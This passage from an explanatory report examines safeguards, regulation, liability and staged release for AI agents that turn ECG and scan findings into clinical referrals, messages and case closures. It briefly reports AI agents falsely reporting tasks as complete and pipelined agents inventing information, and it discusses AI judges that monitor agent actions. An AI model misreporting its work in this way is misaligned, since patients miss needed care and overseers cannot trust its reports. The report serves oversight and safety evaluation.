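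Together, the rules and the judges caught 97%. The rules accepted referral codes for the wrong specialty because the codes themselves were valid, but the judges could compare them with the task. Misreported values were the hardest to catch. In a sample of 40 records that judges had wrongly passed as safe, nine of the judges' explanations mentioned that the value contradicted the record.

Adding more judges raised the score only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85 for all six together, because they mostly missed the same errors. Medical training did not guarantee better error detection. MedGemma, a medical version of a general model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while no other judge missed any.

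Performance in real use would probably be lower than 97%. Ghafouri chose the types of error and also wrote the rules, so the rules were likely to suit the errors, and the tasks were short. False alarms would also be a problem when errors were rare. Only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of actions were wrong, compared with 63% if 5% were wrong.

The gap between 97% in this experiment and about a third at the Charité comes from where the errors started. Ghafouri inserted errors into the agent's actions and left the record accurate, so a judge could find them by comparing the two. At the Charité, many errors started with a false statement in the record, so the actions that followed from it looked well supported.

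### Which errors each safeguard catches

The table applies these results to the referral chain. The clinician column is based partly on judgment, because nobody has tested people and software on the same errors.

| Error | Approving clinician | Fixed rules | AI checker that sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for the wrong patient | Catches it if the patient's details are in view | Catch it | Usually catches it |
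| Order in the note but never placed | Unlikely to notice | Catch it | Usually catches it |
| Referral to the wrong specialty | Often catches it | Miss it | Usually catches it |
| Misquoted test result | Catches it only by opening the result | Catch some | Often misses it |
| False statement in an outside letter | Catches it only by comparing sources | Miss it | Often misses it |
| False AI-ECG finding | Can't tell from the tracing | Miss it | Misses it |
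| Disease that the AI did not flag | Has nothing to approve | Have nothing to check | Has nothing to check |

Software rules can handle the checks in the first two rows reliably and with little effort, so hospitals can save clinicians' attention for contradictions between documents and for closing cases. A doctor who spends her two minutes confirming the patient's number has less time to judge whether the referral makes sense.

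Samuel's false finding would get past all three safeguards. His doctor can't tell from the tracing whether his heart is weak, the order breaks no rules, and an AI checker would find that the order matches the AI-ECG's output. Approval can't make the AI finding more accurate, but it is still useful if the doctor knows that Samuel had a normal echocardiogram last month or that he is too ill for the result to change anything.

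If Samuel's heart is weak but the AI-ECG scores him below the cut-off, the software never drafts an order. His case would then never reach the hospital's approver, rules or AI checker, however good they were.

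## What do regulators require, and who answers for harm?

Hospitals decide for themselves whether to adopt most of the safeguards described so far. In the United States, a company generally needs FDA clearance to sell AI that reads scans or ECGs, but software that turns the result into a referral may not need it. European law will require human oversight of most medical AI, but it won't require a person to approve each action. If a patient is harmed, several people and companies could be responsible, and courts have decided very little about how to divide that responsibility.

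### What US law treats as a medical device

Software is a medical device in the US if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took several kinds of software out of this definition. Some of them, such as lifestyle apps and electronic patient records, which FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* covers, matter little here. Three others matter a lot for referrals and messages:

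- Administrative software for a health care facility. Congress's list, which FDA's *Step 2* quotes, includes appointment schedules, billing and population health management.
- Software that transfers, stores or displays medical data. It loses this exemption if its maker intends it to interpret or analyse the data, according to Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone*.
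- Decision support for clinicians, if it meets four criteria.

The agency explains the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To stay outside device law, decision-support software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, for example a radiologist's report or a blood test result.
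3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 29 January 2026. It made a minor correction to a version from 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) confirms. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was imposing conditions that had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the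 (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size. The guidance isn't binding, so a company can take another approach that satisfies the statute.

Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a single course of action if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads the history of a patient with chronic back pain and recommends referral to a spine surgeon, for a clinician to review and act on.

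The FDA is much stricter about software used for urgent decisions, because a hurried clinician has no time to check how the software reached its recommendation. For example, a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a larger hospital is a medical device, even though it doesn't analyze the image itself.

Results from an FDA-authorized device generally count as medical information if the hospital uses them as the label allows. Ruth's calcium software is a device because it measures something on an image, but a second program can use her score to recommend a referral without analysing any image. If the vendor combines both steps in one software function, the whole function is a device. How the vendor divides the chain can therefore affect how much FDA review it gets.

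### The rule for triage and notification software

Software that flags suspected strokes or lung clots falls under a federal rule, 21 CFR 892.2080, which covers software that notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. The software may not mark a specific location in the original image or remove any case from the reading queue. It runs alongside the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". The FDA also describes this product type as providing no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification.

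UTMB's emergency messages include a screenshot with a crosshair over the lesion. That feature would have to be justified by a different clearance or by the argument that a copied screenshot is not the original image.

Makers of triage software have to show that it works as triage, for instance that clinicians look at flagged scans sooner. They also have to report its accuracy in important groups of patients and describe when it may fail. The rule does not require them to test what a hospital's other programs do with the flag. If a hospital sets brain-bleed alerts to trigger consultation requests or messages to patients, the company's test results don't show whether this is safe.

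### Applying the law to Ruth and Samuel

The triage rule doesn't cover either patient's AI, because coronary calcium is not urgent and an ECG is not a radiological image. The table shows how US law probably applies to the steps in each patient's case.

| Software function | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the calcium on Ruth's scan | Device | Analyses a medical image |
| Estimates from Samuel's ECG whether his heart is weak | Device | Analyses an ECG |
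| Copies either result into the EHR unchanged | Not a device | Only transfers data |
| Suggests a cardiology referral to Ruth's doctor, with reasons | Not a device, or no enforcement | Clinician can review the basis and decide |
| Tells Ruth that she should consider a statin | Device | Gives a recommendation to a patient |
| Books Samuel's echocardiogram after his doctor signs the order | Not a device | Administrative |
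| Decides that Samuel needs the test and orders it | Unclear | See below |

The message to Ruth is the surprising row, because the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. Under its other policies, however, the agency chooses not to regulate some low-risk products of this kind. A message that only reports her calcium score might avoid being classified as a device, but it would be less useful to her.

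Under the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that software describe how its makers tested it and identify any missing information about the patient. A draft order that met this standard would show Samuel's doctor how often the AI-ECG is right and whether Samuel has had a recent echocardiogram. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for the criterion, but the experiments with wrong AI advice suggest that clinicians who can check a recommendation often don't.

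An agent that orders Samuel's test by itself can't use the decision-support exemption, because it doesn't give a clinician a recommendation to consider. Its maker might argue that it qualifies for the exemption for administrative software, since Congress's list of administrative functions includes scheduling and population health management. The FDA could reply that deciding who needs a heart scan is a medical judgment. None of the examples in the FDA's guidance involves software that places a referral without a clinician.

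### Is there a gap?

Samuel's kind of AI-ECG is on the market. In September 2025, the FDA cleared Bunkerhill's ECG-EF, which looks for a weakly pumping heart, as a class II (moderate-risk) device. Clearance means the agency found it substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Products in this category suggest the likelihood of a weak heart "for further referral or diagnostic follow-up", according to wording reproduced in RegDataLab's *QYE — Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*. According to Innolitics, a competing product from Tempus supports clinicians' decisions about whether a patient needs a referral, and its results should not be used to direct treatment.

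According to *Bunkerhill Secures FDA Clearance for ECG-EF*, a press release republished by Content Engine, Bunkerhill offers ECG-EF inside Carebricks, where agents can notify care teams, route referrals and request insurers' approval. Only some of the company's algorithms have FDA clearance, according to Dina. That isn't necessarily a violation, because some may not need it.

This is arguably a gap because the product was cleared on the assumption that somebody would make a decision. A flag that is wrong three times out of five, as in EAGLE, can still be useful if a doctor combines it with what she knows about the patient. If an agent turns every flag into an order, nobody makes the judgment that the cleared product is meant to support. When a product has both device and non-device functions, the FDA's review concerns the safety and effectiveness of the device function, but a hospital may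 assume that the review of the model covers the rest of the system. It is also unclear who counts as the manufacturer when hospital staff assemble an agent from a vendor's parts.

Hospitals can reasonably argue that the FDA is the wrong body to review this step. A federal reviewer can't test in advance whether an automatic echocardiogram order is sensible, because that depends on the local patients, the length of the queue and how the EHR routes orders. Hospitals have long let nurses give vaccines or order routine tests under standing instructions, without a doctor deciding each case. A hospital can also correct a bad rule the same day, whereas a new FDA submission could take months, and patients could meanwhile miss the follow-up that the agent was supposed to ensure.

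The argument for local control is strong where a clinician signs each order, and for low-risk tests. It is weaker for software that acts alone, because it relies on every hospital having the staff and the will to test the chain from the AI finding to the completed visit. In the case of the VA's missing orders, FDA review of an AI model would not have found a faulty list of destinations at one hospital, but the hospital and the VA's leadership didn't find it before the switch either. More FDA clearances may not be the best remedy. The most serious gap is that US device law doesn't clearly require anyone to test the whole chain.

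### Human oversight in the European Union

Two EU laws apply to AI that reads scans or ECGs. Under the Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such an assessment. Manufacturers can cover both laws in a single procedure.

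Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

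Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output, though it does require two people to confirm results from certain biometric identification systems. An agent that places referrals unless a clinician cancels them could therefore comply, if clinicians have a realistic chance to notice mistakes. Software that acts alone might also comply, if staff monitor it and can reverse its actions. A hospital can easily withdraw an echocardiogram order, but it can't undo telling a patient that their heart is failing.

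These duties do not apply yet. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and the earlier one is for uses that the act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly, so Article 14 may never govern Samuel's AI-ECG in its present form. The Medical Device Regulation already applies to the AI-ECG.

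Under European law, software that only stores, transmits or searches for data is generally not a medical device, but a program that selects which patients need a cardiologist probably is, because it provides information for a medical decision. As in the United States, a vendor could describe the same agent as either kind of software.

### The Royal College draft in the United Kingdom

Britain's Royal College of Radiologists has produced a consultation draft of the second edition of its professional guidance, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*. The wording may still change. The draft allows language models and other AI tools to help with follow-up and communication, provided there is a "clear separation between decision support and clinical responsibility". Radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting an image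 whether or not they used AI.

When AI flags an urgent finding such as a brain bleed, the college prefers that the software move the scan up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist then reads it and decides whether to issue a critical alert. This British approach works only if a radiologist is available to read the scan promptly. American triage software can message a whole stroke team before anyone has read the scan, which is quicker but sends false alerts to more people.

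The draft would also require hospitals to use AI only for its approved purpose, and it warns against "scope creep" beyond validated uses. An agent that used a triage flag to order treatment would be a clear example. When an analysis is complete, AI platforms would have to send a notice listing the conditions they looked for and the software's sensitivity and specificity for each. A radiologist could then tell a clear result from a scan that the software never processed.

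The draft does little for Samuel because it covers only image analysis. Even for Ruth, the college makes the radiologist responsible for interpreting her scan but doesn't settle who must make sure she sees a cardiologist.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused them harm by doing so. The details vary by country and US state, but the main parties' legal positions are recognizably different.

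The developer is liable for defects in the software and for failing to warn about its limits. FDA clearance is not a complete defence. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to bring state-law claims over a device that had gone through the same type of clearance as ECG-EF. A developer will usually argue that its label left the decision to a clinician, but this argument is much weaker if the same company sells an agent that removes the clinician. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

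The hospital chose the software, set the cut-off and decided who gets the messages, so it is the natural defendant when those choices cause harm. It may also be liable for its employees' mistakes. If its own team built the agent, it has taken on much of the developer's role, and its contract with the vendor may leave it with most of the cost.

Clinicians are normally expected to follow up the results of tests they order. If Samuel's surgeon signs a drafted referral, it becomes the surgeon's order, and the fact that software wrote it will be a weak defence. A clinician's duty to the patient is less clear when software adds an analysis that the clinician never requested and may not know about.

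A radiologist is responsible for the reading. The difficult case is a finding that arrives after the report is finished. In the British draft, the college suggests that the radiologist may want to look again and amend the report, but someone first has to tell them about the new result.

The receiving specialist usually has the fewest obligations until the clinic accepts the patient. But an automatic referral can sit in the clinic's queue for weeks while everyone else believes that cardiology has taken over. A clinic that rejects such a referral without telling anyone could share the blame for any harm that follows.

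### A finding that nobody requested

Nobody requested Ruth's calcium score. The emergency doctor wanted to know about her ribs, the radiologist was looking at the whole chest, and her primary care doctor may not have known about the scan. Each can argue that someone else was responsible for acting on the finding.

It seems fairer to make the hospital, rather than the primary care doctor, responsible for the finding until a named clinician accepts it, since the hospital switched on the software and is the only party that can see every result. There is a case for choosing the primary care doctor, who knows Ruth and would prescribe the statin, but that would let a hospital create work for an outside doctor just by sending a message. Making the hospital responsible would take staff time, and some hospitals might respond by not running the software at all, which would leave patients like Ruth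 with no finding to follow up.

Suppose the message about Ruth's calcium stays unread for eight months, and then she has a heart attack. If the doctor had left the practice and the hospital kept sending messages to the old inbox, the hospital looks responsible. If the doctor was there and never checked the inbox, the doctor looks responsible. Responsibility is less clear in the most likely case, where the doctor gets thousands of automated messages a year and missed this one. A court might ask whether a reasonable doctor would have found it, and whether the hospital knew that such messages often go unread. A log that proves delivery does not settle either question, and it could hurt the hospital by showing that nobody followed up on the unopened message.

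Ruth would still have to prove that the delay caused her heart attack. A statin lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, so she might have had the heart attack anyway. The defence could also point out that she got the same message through the patient portal. For a missed lung clot or brain bleed, the link between delay and harm is usually easier to show.

No published court decision appears to have settled who is liable for an unread AI alert or a referral that an AI agent placed. The nearest cases involve ordinary software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a US appeals court revived a lawsuit against the maker of an EHR. The plaintiffs argued that its ordering screen had led to a gap in monitoring after surgery. The ruling did not establish that the company was at fault. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so clear precedents may take years.

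### What mock jurors think

In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when AI had flagged it, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from AZmed, which sells radiology AI. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

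Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to about a third if jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

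A hospital that measures its software's PPV may therefore be able to defend a doctor who reasonably dismissed an alert. But the same number could count against the hospital if the software orders a test automatically and the patient suffers a complication. If the PPV is 40%, the patient's lawyer will ask why the hospital let the software order tests when most of its alerts were wrong.

In a second experiment, the team varied how the radiologist used the AI. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes 282 participants, acting as jurors, who read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient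 if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

The patient's injury was identical in both versions, so jurors were responding to how careful the radiologist appeared. Two readings take longer, and Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. The British draft, by contrast, recommends a first look without AI only for trainees. For other radiologists, the college wants the AI analysis to be ready before they start reading.

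Both experiments involved a doctor who overruled a correct AI finding. In an earlier experiment on chemotherapy doses, described in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, mock jurors judged physicians who accepted AI advice more favourably, even when the advice was wrong and harmed the patient. Doctors who learn of these results may decide that agreeing with the software is safer for them. An approval step would then be less useful, because clinicians would have a legal reason to sign drafts they doubt.

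Written scenarios leave out expert witnesses, lawyers' arguments and the jury's discussion, any of which could change a verdict. The doctors in these scenarios had also looked at the finding and made a decision, so it remains unknown whether jurors would be harsher or kinder to a doctor who never opened the message.

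## What should be shown before a step runs without approval?

There is little legal guidance on testing the whole chain, so each hospital has to decide how much evidence it wants before software acts without approval. Moving a scan up a reading list needs fairly little proof, while closing a patient's follow-up needs a lot, even though it looks like clerical work. The one real precedent is in diabetes care, where software has been allowed since 2018 to tell patients, without a specialist looking at their images first, that they need an eye doctor.

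### Seven actions compared

A hospital can judge each action by the harm a mistake would do, the harm a delay would do, whether staff can undo the action, and whether anyone would notice the error. The ratings in the table are judgments about typical cases.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Harm if delayed | Can staff undo it? | Would anyone notice the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a reading list | Low: other scans wait longer | High for a brain bleed | Yes | Yes, when a radiologist reads the scan |
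| Message the ordering clinician | Low, but adds to alert fatigue | Depends on the finding | Mostly, with a correction | Often, if the clinician opens it |
| Draft a referral | Low until someone signs it | Moderate | Yes | Sometimes, at signing |
| Place a referral unless a clinician cancels it | Moderate: unnecessary tests | Moderate | Until the appointment | Usually at the appointment, perhaps weeks later |
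| Message a patient | Moderate: fear or false reassurance | Low to moderate | No | Patients often can't tell |
| Close a follow-up | High: a cancer may go untreated | Very low | Only if someone thinks to reopen it | Probably nobody |
| Call an emergency team | High: strong drugs or an invasive procedure | Very high | Only in the first minutes | Yes, usually within the hour |

The last column deserves the most weight because a faulty rule makes the same mistake for every similar patient until somebody notices, whereas a doctor's mistake usually affects one patient. An error that staff discover within the hour may affect one or two people, but one that goes unnoticed for two years, like the fault in the Philips heart-monitoring service, can affect thousands.

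Reordering a reading list is the easiest action to automate, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Calling an emergency team is the hardest to judge, because patients could die from either a wrong call or a late one. A quick human check makes sense where a cardiologist is on duty, as in ARISE. The case for an automatic call is stronger at a small hospital with no cardiologist available overnight.

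A referral's risk rating depends on the test or procedure it leads to. An automatic order for an echocardiogram might waste a patient's afternoon, and staff can cancel it until the appointment. An automatic order for a catheter procedure would need far more evidence before it could run without approval, even though the software might place both orders in the same way.

### Why closing a follow-up is so risky

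A wrong referral usually brings the patient to someone who can find the mistake. But if software wrongly closes Ruth's case, later steps are unlikely to correct the error, because the reminders stop and it looks from her record as if someone has dealt with the calcium. In the Charité experiment, more than half of the high-severity errors arose when an agent reported that a task was complete.

The patients involved may also be seriously ill. If software wrongly closed cases like the neglected ones in White and colleagues' study, about four in ten of the errors could be dangerous. Closing a finished case a week sooner would save a navigator only a few minutes.

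There is still a good argument for automating some closures. Most of the cases that looked neglected in White's coded data needed no further action, and a navigator who has to open every such record has less time for patients who still need follow-up. A sensible compromise would let software close a case only when it finds a final report that covers the right type of scan and body part and mentions the original finding. A person would handle any case that depends on interpreting a note, for example to tell whether the patient refused a scan or asked for time to think.

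Even a published definition of completion can be too loose for software that closes cases automatically. The American College of Radiology's *Closing the Results Loop Draft Measure Specifications* (2021) contains nine measures of follow-up for unexpected, non-urgent findings. Under the main measure, a patient with several findings counts as a success after follow-up of just one. Suppose a CT shows both a lung nodule and a kidney mass, and the patient has another chest CT for the nodule. The hospital gets credit. That is harmless in a quality score, and the specifications say that each finding still needs tracking, but software that used the same rule would close the case without follow-up of the kidney mass.

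### The precedent of diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness. In the US, fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, software that reads photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease.

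Before the trial began, the researchers locked the software and set targets of above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care offices. The offices' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them.

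The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Among the 819 people with complete results, it found 173 of 198 cases, including all 16 of the most advanced type. It also flagged 65 people who did not have the disease. About 73% of its positive results were therefore correct, compared with roughly 40% for the AI-ECG in EAGLE. That share would be slightly lower in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately enrolled extra people at higher risk. The confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target.

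An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. At that rate, the software would have missed about 6 of the 198 cases in the clinic, but it missed 25. Part of the gap comes from the stricter comparison, because the Wisconsin centre saw more of each retina than the software did. Still, the laboratory figure did not reliably predict how the software would perform in a clinic.

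In the trial, the software also compared well with the realistic alternatives. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Many other patients would have had no exam. The FDA authorized the software in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The researchers' affiliations include IDx, the software's manufacturer.

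Newer products still go through this kind of testing. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a competing system in more than 1,200 patients. Its authors again include people from the company that makes the system.

### Whether patients reached an eye doctor

The 2018 trial measured accuracy but not whether patients got care. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) looked at whether patients got an eye exam and went to the visit after it. The trial randomized 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor along with some education about why the eye exam mattered.

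All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group. The software flagged 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months. The other nine did not, although staff had given them the result and explained it on the spot.

Wolf and colleagues compare the 64% follow-up rate among flagged patients with the control group's 22%, but the flagged patients had just been told that something was wrong with their eyes, while the control group had only been told that they were due for a check. A retina specialist's review of the images put the software's specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flagged patients did not have the disease. The FDA had not cleared the software for patients as young as those in the study.

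*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies, including this one. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend their referral after AI-assisted screening (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The team rates this evidence as low-certainty, partly because some programmes added text reminders or phone calls to book the visit.

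The most informative of the six is a trial in Rwanda. Software determined who needed a referral in both groups, but one group got the result immediately and the other got it three to five days later, after people had graded the images. Of the patients referred, 51.5% attended after an immediate result and 39.6% after a delayed one. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling patients while they are still in the clinic, which a human grader on site could also do. However, Ruth and Samuel will usually have gone home before anyone can talk to them.

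Larger programmes also report better access to screening. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Johns Hopkins primary care sites in 2021, where 54.5% of patients in the AI group completed retinal screening, compared with 40.3% in the comparison group. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

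### What does not carry over

Eye screening is a much narrower task than managing a hospital's referrals. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, screening has two possible results. Either the patient has disease that needs a specialist, or they should be tested again in 12 months. If the software misses the disease, the next test could find it, provided the patient comes back. But Samuel's hospital has no plan to repeat his ECG if the model misses his weak heart.

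The patient also came for an eye test and is waiting for the result, whereas Ruth came about her ribs, and the hospital first has to work out who should tell her about the calcium. In both cases, a specialist examines the patient before any invasive treatment, so this safeguard carries over to a cardiology referral but not to an automatic drug order.

When the manufacturer paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, researchers ran another study to test the new combination at eight primary care sites (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). By contrast, a hospital that buys a new CT scanner rarely repeats the tests of every algorithm that reads its scans.

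*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes liability by contract, and calls this exceptional. A hospital whose own staff assemble an agent can't expect the same protection.

Finally, a negative result covers less than a patient might think. In the 2018 trial, the Wisconsin centre saw possible signs of age-related macular degeneration, a different retinal disease, in 26 people. The software did not flag 13 of them, because it was not designed to detect that disease. A patient who hears "no diabetic eye disease" may conclude that their eyes are healthy and skip visits to the optician.

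### Should hospitals wait?

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the US who build, install or use healthcare AI. Nearly all said that current systems need human oversight, and some did not want that to change. One said, "we don't like autonomy here." Another argued that society has no framework for letting something that is sometimes wrong act in a high-stakes setting.

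Eye screening already uses fully autonomous AI, contrary to the study's conclusion that none exists in clinical care. One such system, IDx-DR, is in more than 1,000 clinics by its manufacturer's count. The interviewees were probably thinking of language-model agents, for which the conclusion is closer to the truth. Some participants were recommended by others, and few were practising clinicians, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

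One interviewee made a more useful distinction, saying that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up gives doctors a chance to correct mistakes, but not in an emergency room, where many decisions are irreversible. This distinction fits Samuel's echocardiogram well. It also explains why a wrong closure is dangerous, since it removes the follow-up meant to correct the mistake.

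Other interviewees said that companies concentrate on administrative work such as billing and insurance approvals because errors there rarely hurt anyone. Closing a follow-up can easily be counted as administrative work too, since the software only changes a status in the EHR.

The opposing argument is that waiting also harms patients. In Wolf's control group, 64 of 82 young people had no eye exam within six months, despite a referral and an explanation. Half of the patients flagged in EAGLE did not get the recommended echocardiogram. If a hospital requires a signature for every order, its error reports will not include these patients, because the software made no error.

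This argument is persuasive for safe tests that many patients miss, if the hospital can handle the extra appointments. It is much weaker for invasive procedures and closures, where the interviewees' caution seems right. For echocardiograms, a hospital could test the argument by randomizing flagged patients to a drafted order or an automatic one, then measuring the completed tests, the weak hearts found and the effect on other patients' waiting times.

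### Release in stages

Hospitals don't have to choose between approving everything and approving nothing. They can release each action in five stages and stop at whichever one the evidence supports. For Samuel's order, the stages would be:

1. **Retrospective test on local data.** The hospital runs the software on its own old ECGs and compares the results with echocardiograms that patients had at the time.
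2. **Silent running.** The software processes live cases, but staff only record the orders it would have placed.
3. **Approval of every action.** A clinician signs or refuses each order.
4. **Approval of samples.** Most orders go out directly, and a clinician reviews a random share before release.
5. **Autonomy within limits.** The software acts alone, but only for certain patients and up to a daily maximum.

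The first stage, which uses old records, shows how accurate the model is on the hospital's patients and machines. It can't reveal a broken data feed, and old records are more complete than live ones because staff have had time to correct them. Running the software silently on live data exposes it to missing results, late updates and doctors who have moved. It also shows how many orders the echocardiography lab would receive.

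Running the software silently raises an ethical problem if it finds something urgent. If it flags a lung clot that the radiologist missed, the hospital can't record the finding and leave the patient untreated. Somebody has to review urgent findings quickly and have the authority to act on them, so the test is no longer completely silent.

In the third stage, the share of refused orders may understate the error rate, because people may be signing orders without checking them. In Biro's experiment, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A hospital can test for this by having a second clinician judge a sample of cases from the record, without seeing the draft.

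Testing at each stage has to cover the whole chain, not just its separate parts. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which agents that rarely invented information when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when connected in a pipeline. Ye and colleagues argue that each level of autonomy inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it, and that evidence should show a system is good enough for a specific purpose. Good results with drafted referrals therefore do not justify automatic closures.

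Fan and colleagues also propose introducing agents into clinical use in stages and judging them on task performance, process reliability, evidence traceability, safety, clinical usefulness and external validation. Few studies cover all of these. In a review cited by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, 83% of agent evaluations assessed technical correctness, but only 5% assessed how the agent behaved over time.

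### How many error-free cases are enough?

A clean record over a few hundred cases proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, or more cases if any errors occur.

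| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

These numbers are large for a single hospital. UTMB's calcium software identifies five to ten high-risk patients a month, so collecting 3,000 messages for these patients would take at least 25 years. UTMB could check 3,000 scans in about seven months, but most scans lead to no message, so checking them would do little to test whether the messages are right. Hospitals that use the same software could pool their results, but each would still have to test its own routing.

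The same requirement applies to each group of patients the hospital wants to make a claim about. If 10% of patients need an interpreter, a general sample of 3,000 includes only about 300 of them. Finding no errors among those 300 rules out an error rate above 1 in 100 for that group, but not one above 1 in 1,000.

The formula also assumes that every error is noticed. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, and the hospital needs 5,000 cases instead of 3,000 for the same bound. Errors can also cluster, so 3,000 orders with no detected errors at one clinic are weak evidence that another clinic's list of destinations is correct.

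The hospital has to define an error before it can count errors. Most of Samuel's fellow patients with positive AI-ECGs have normal hearts, and an echocardiogram can still be a reasonable way to confirm that. If every normal echocardiogram counted as an error, no AI-ECG would pass. A better definition would cover orders for the wrong patient, for someone who had the test last month, or for someone too ill to benefit. The hospital should track the share of normal echocardiograms separately and set a separate limit for it.

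A target of 1 in 1,000 won't suit every action. For unnecessary messages to clinicians, a rate of 1 in 100 might be acceptable, which takes 300 cases to show. For closures, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable minimum standard. Checking the 3,000 records needed to show that would take 250 hours at five minutes each, or about six weeks of one person's work.

### What to measure after release

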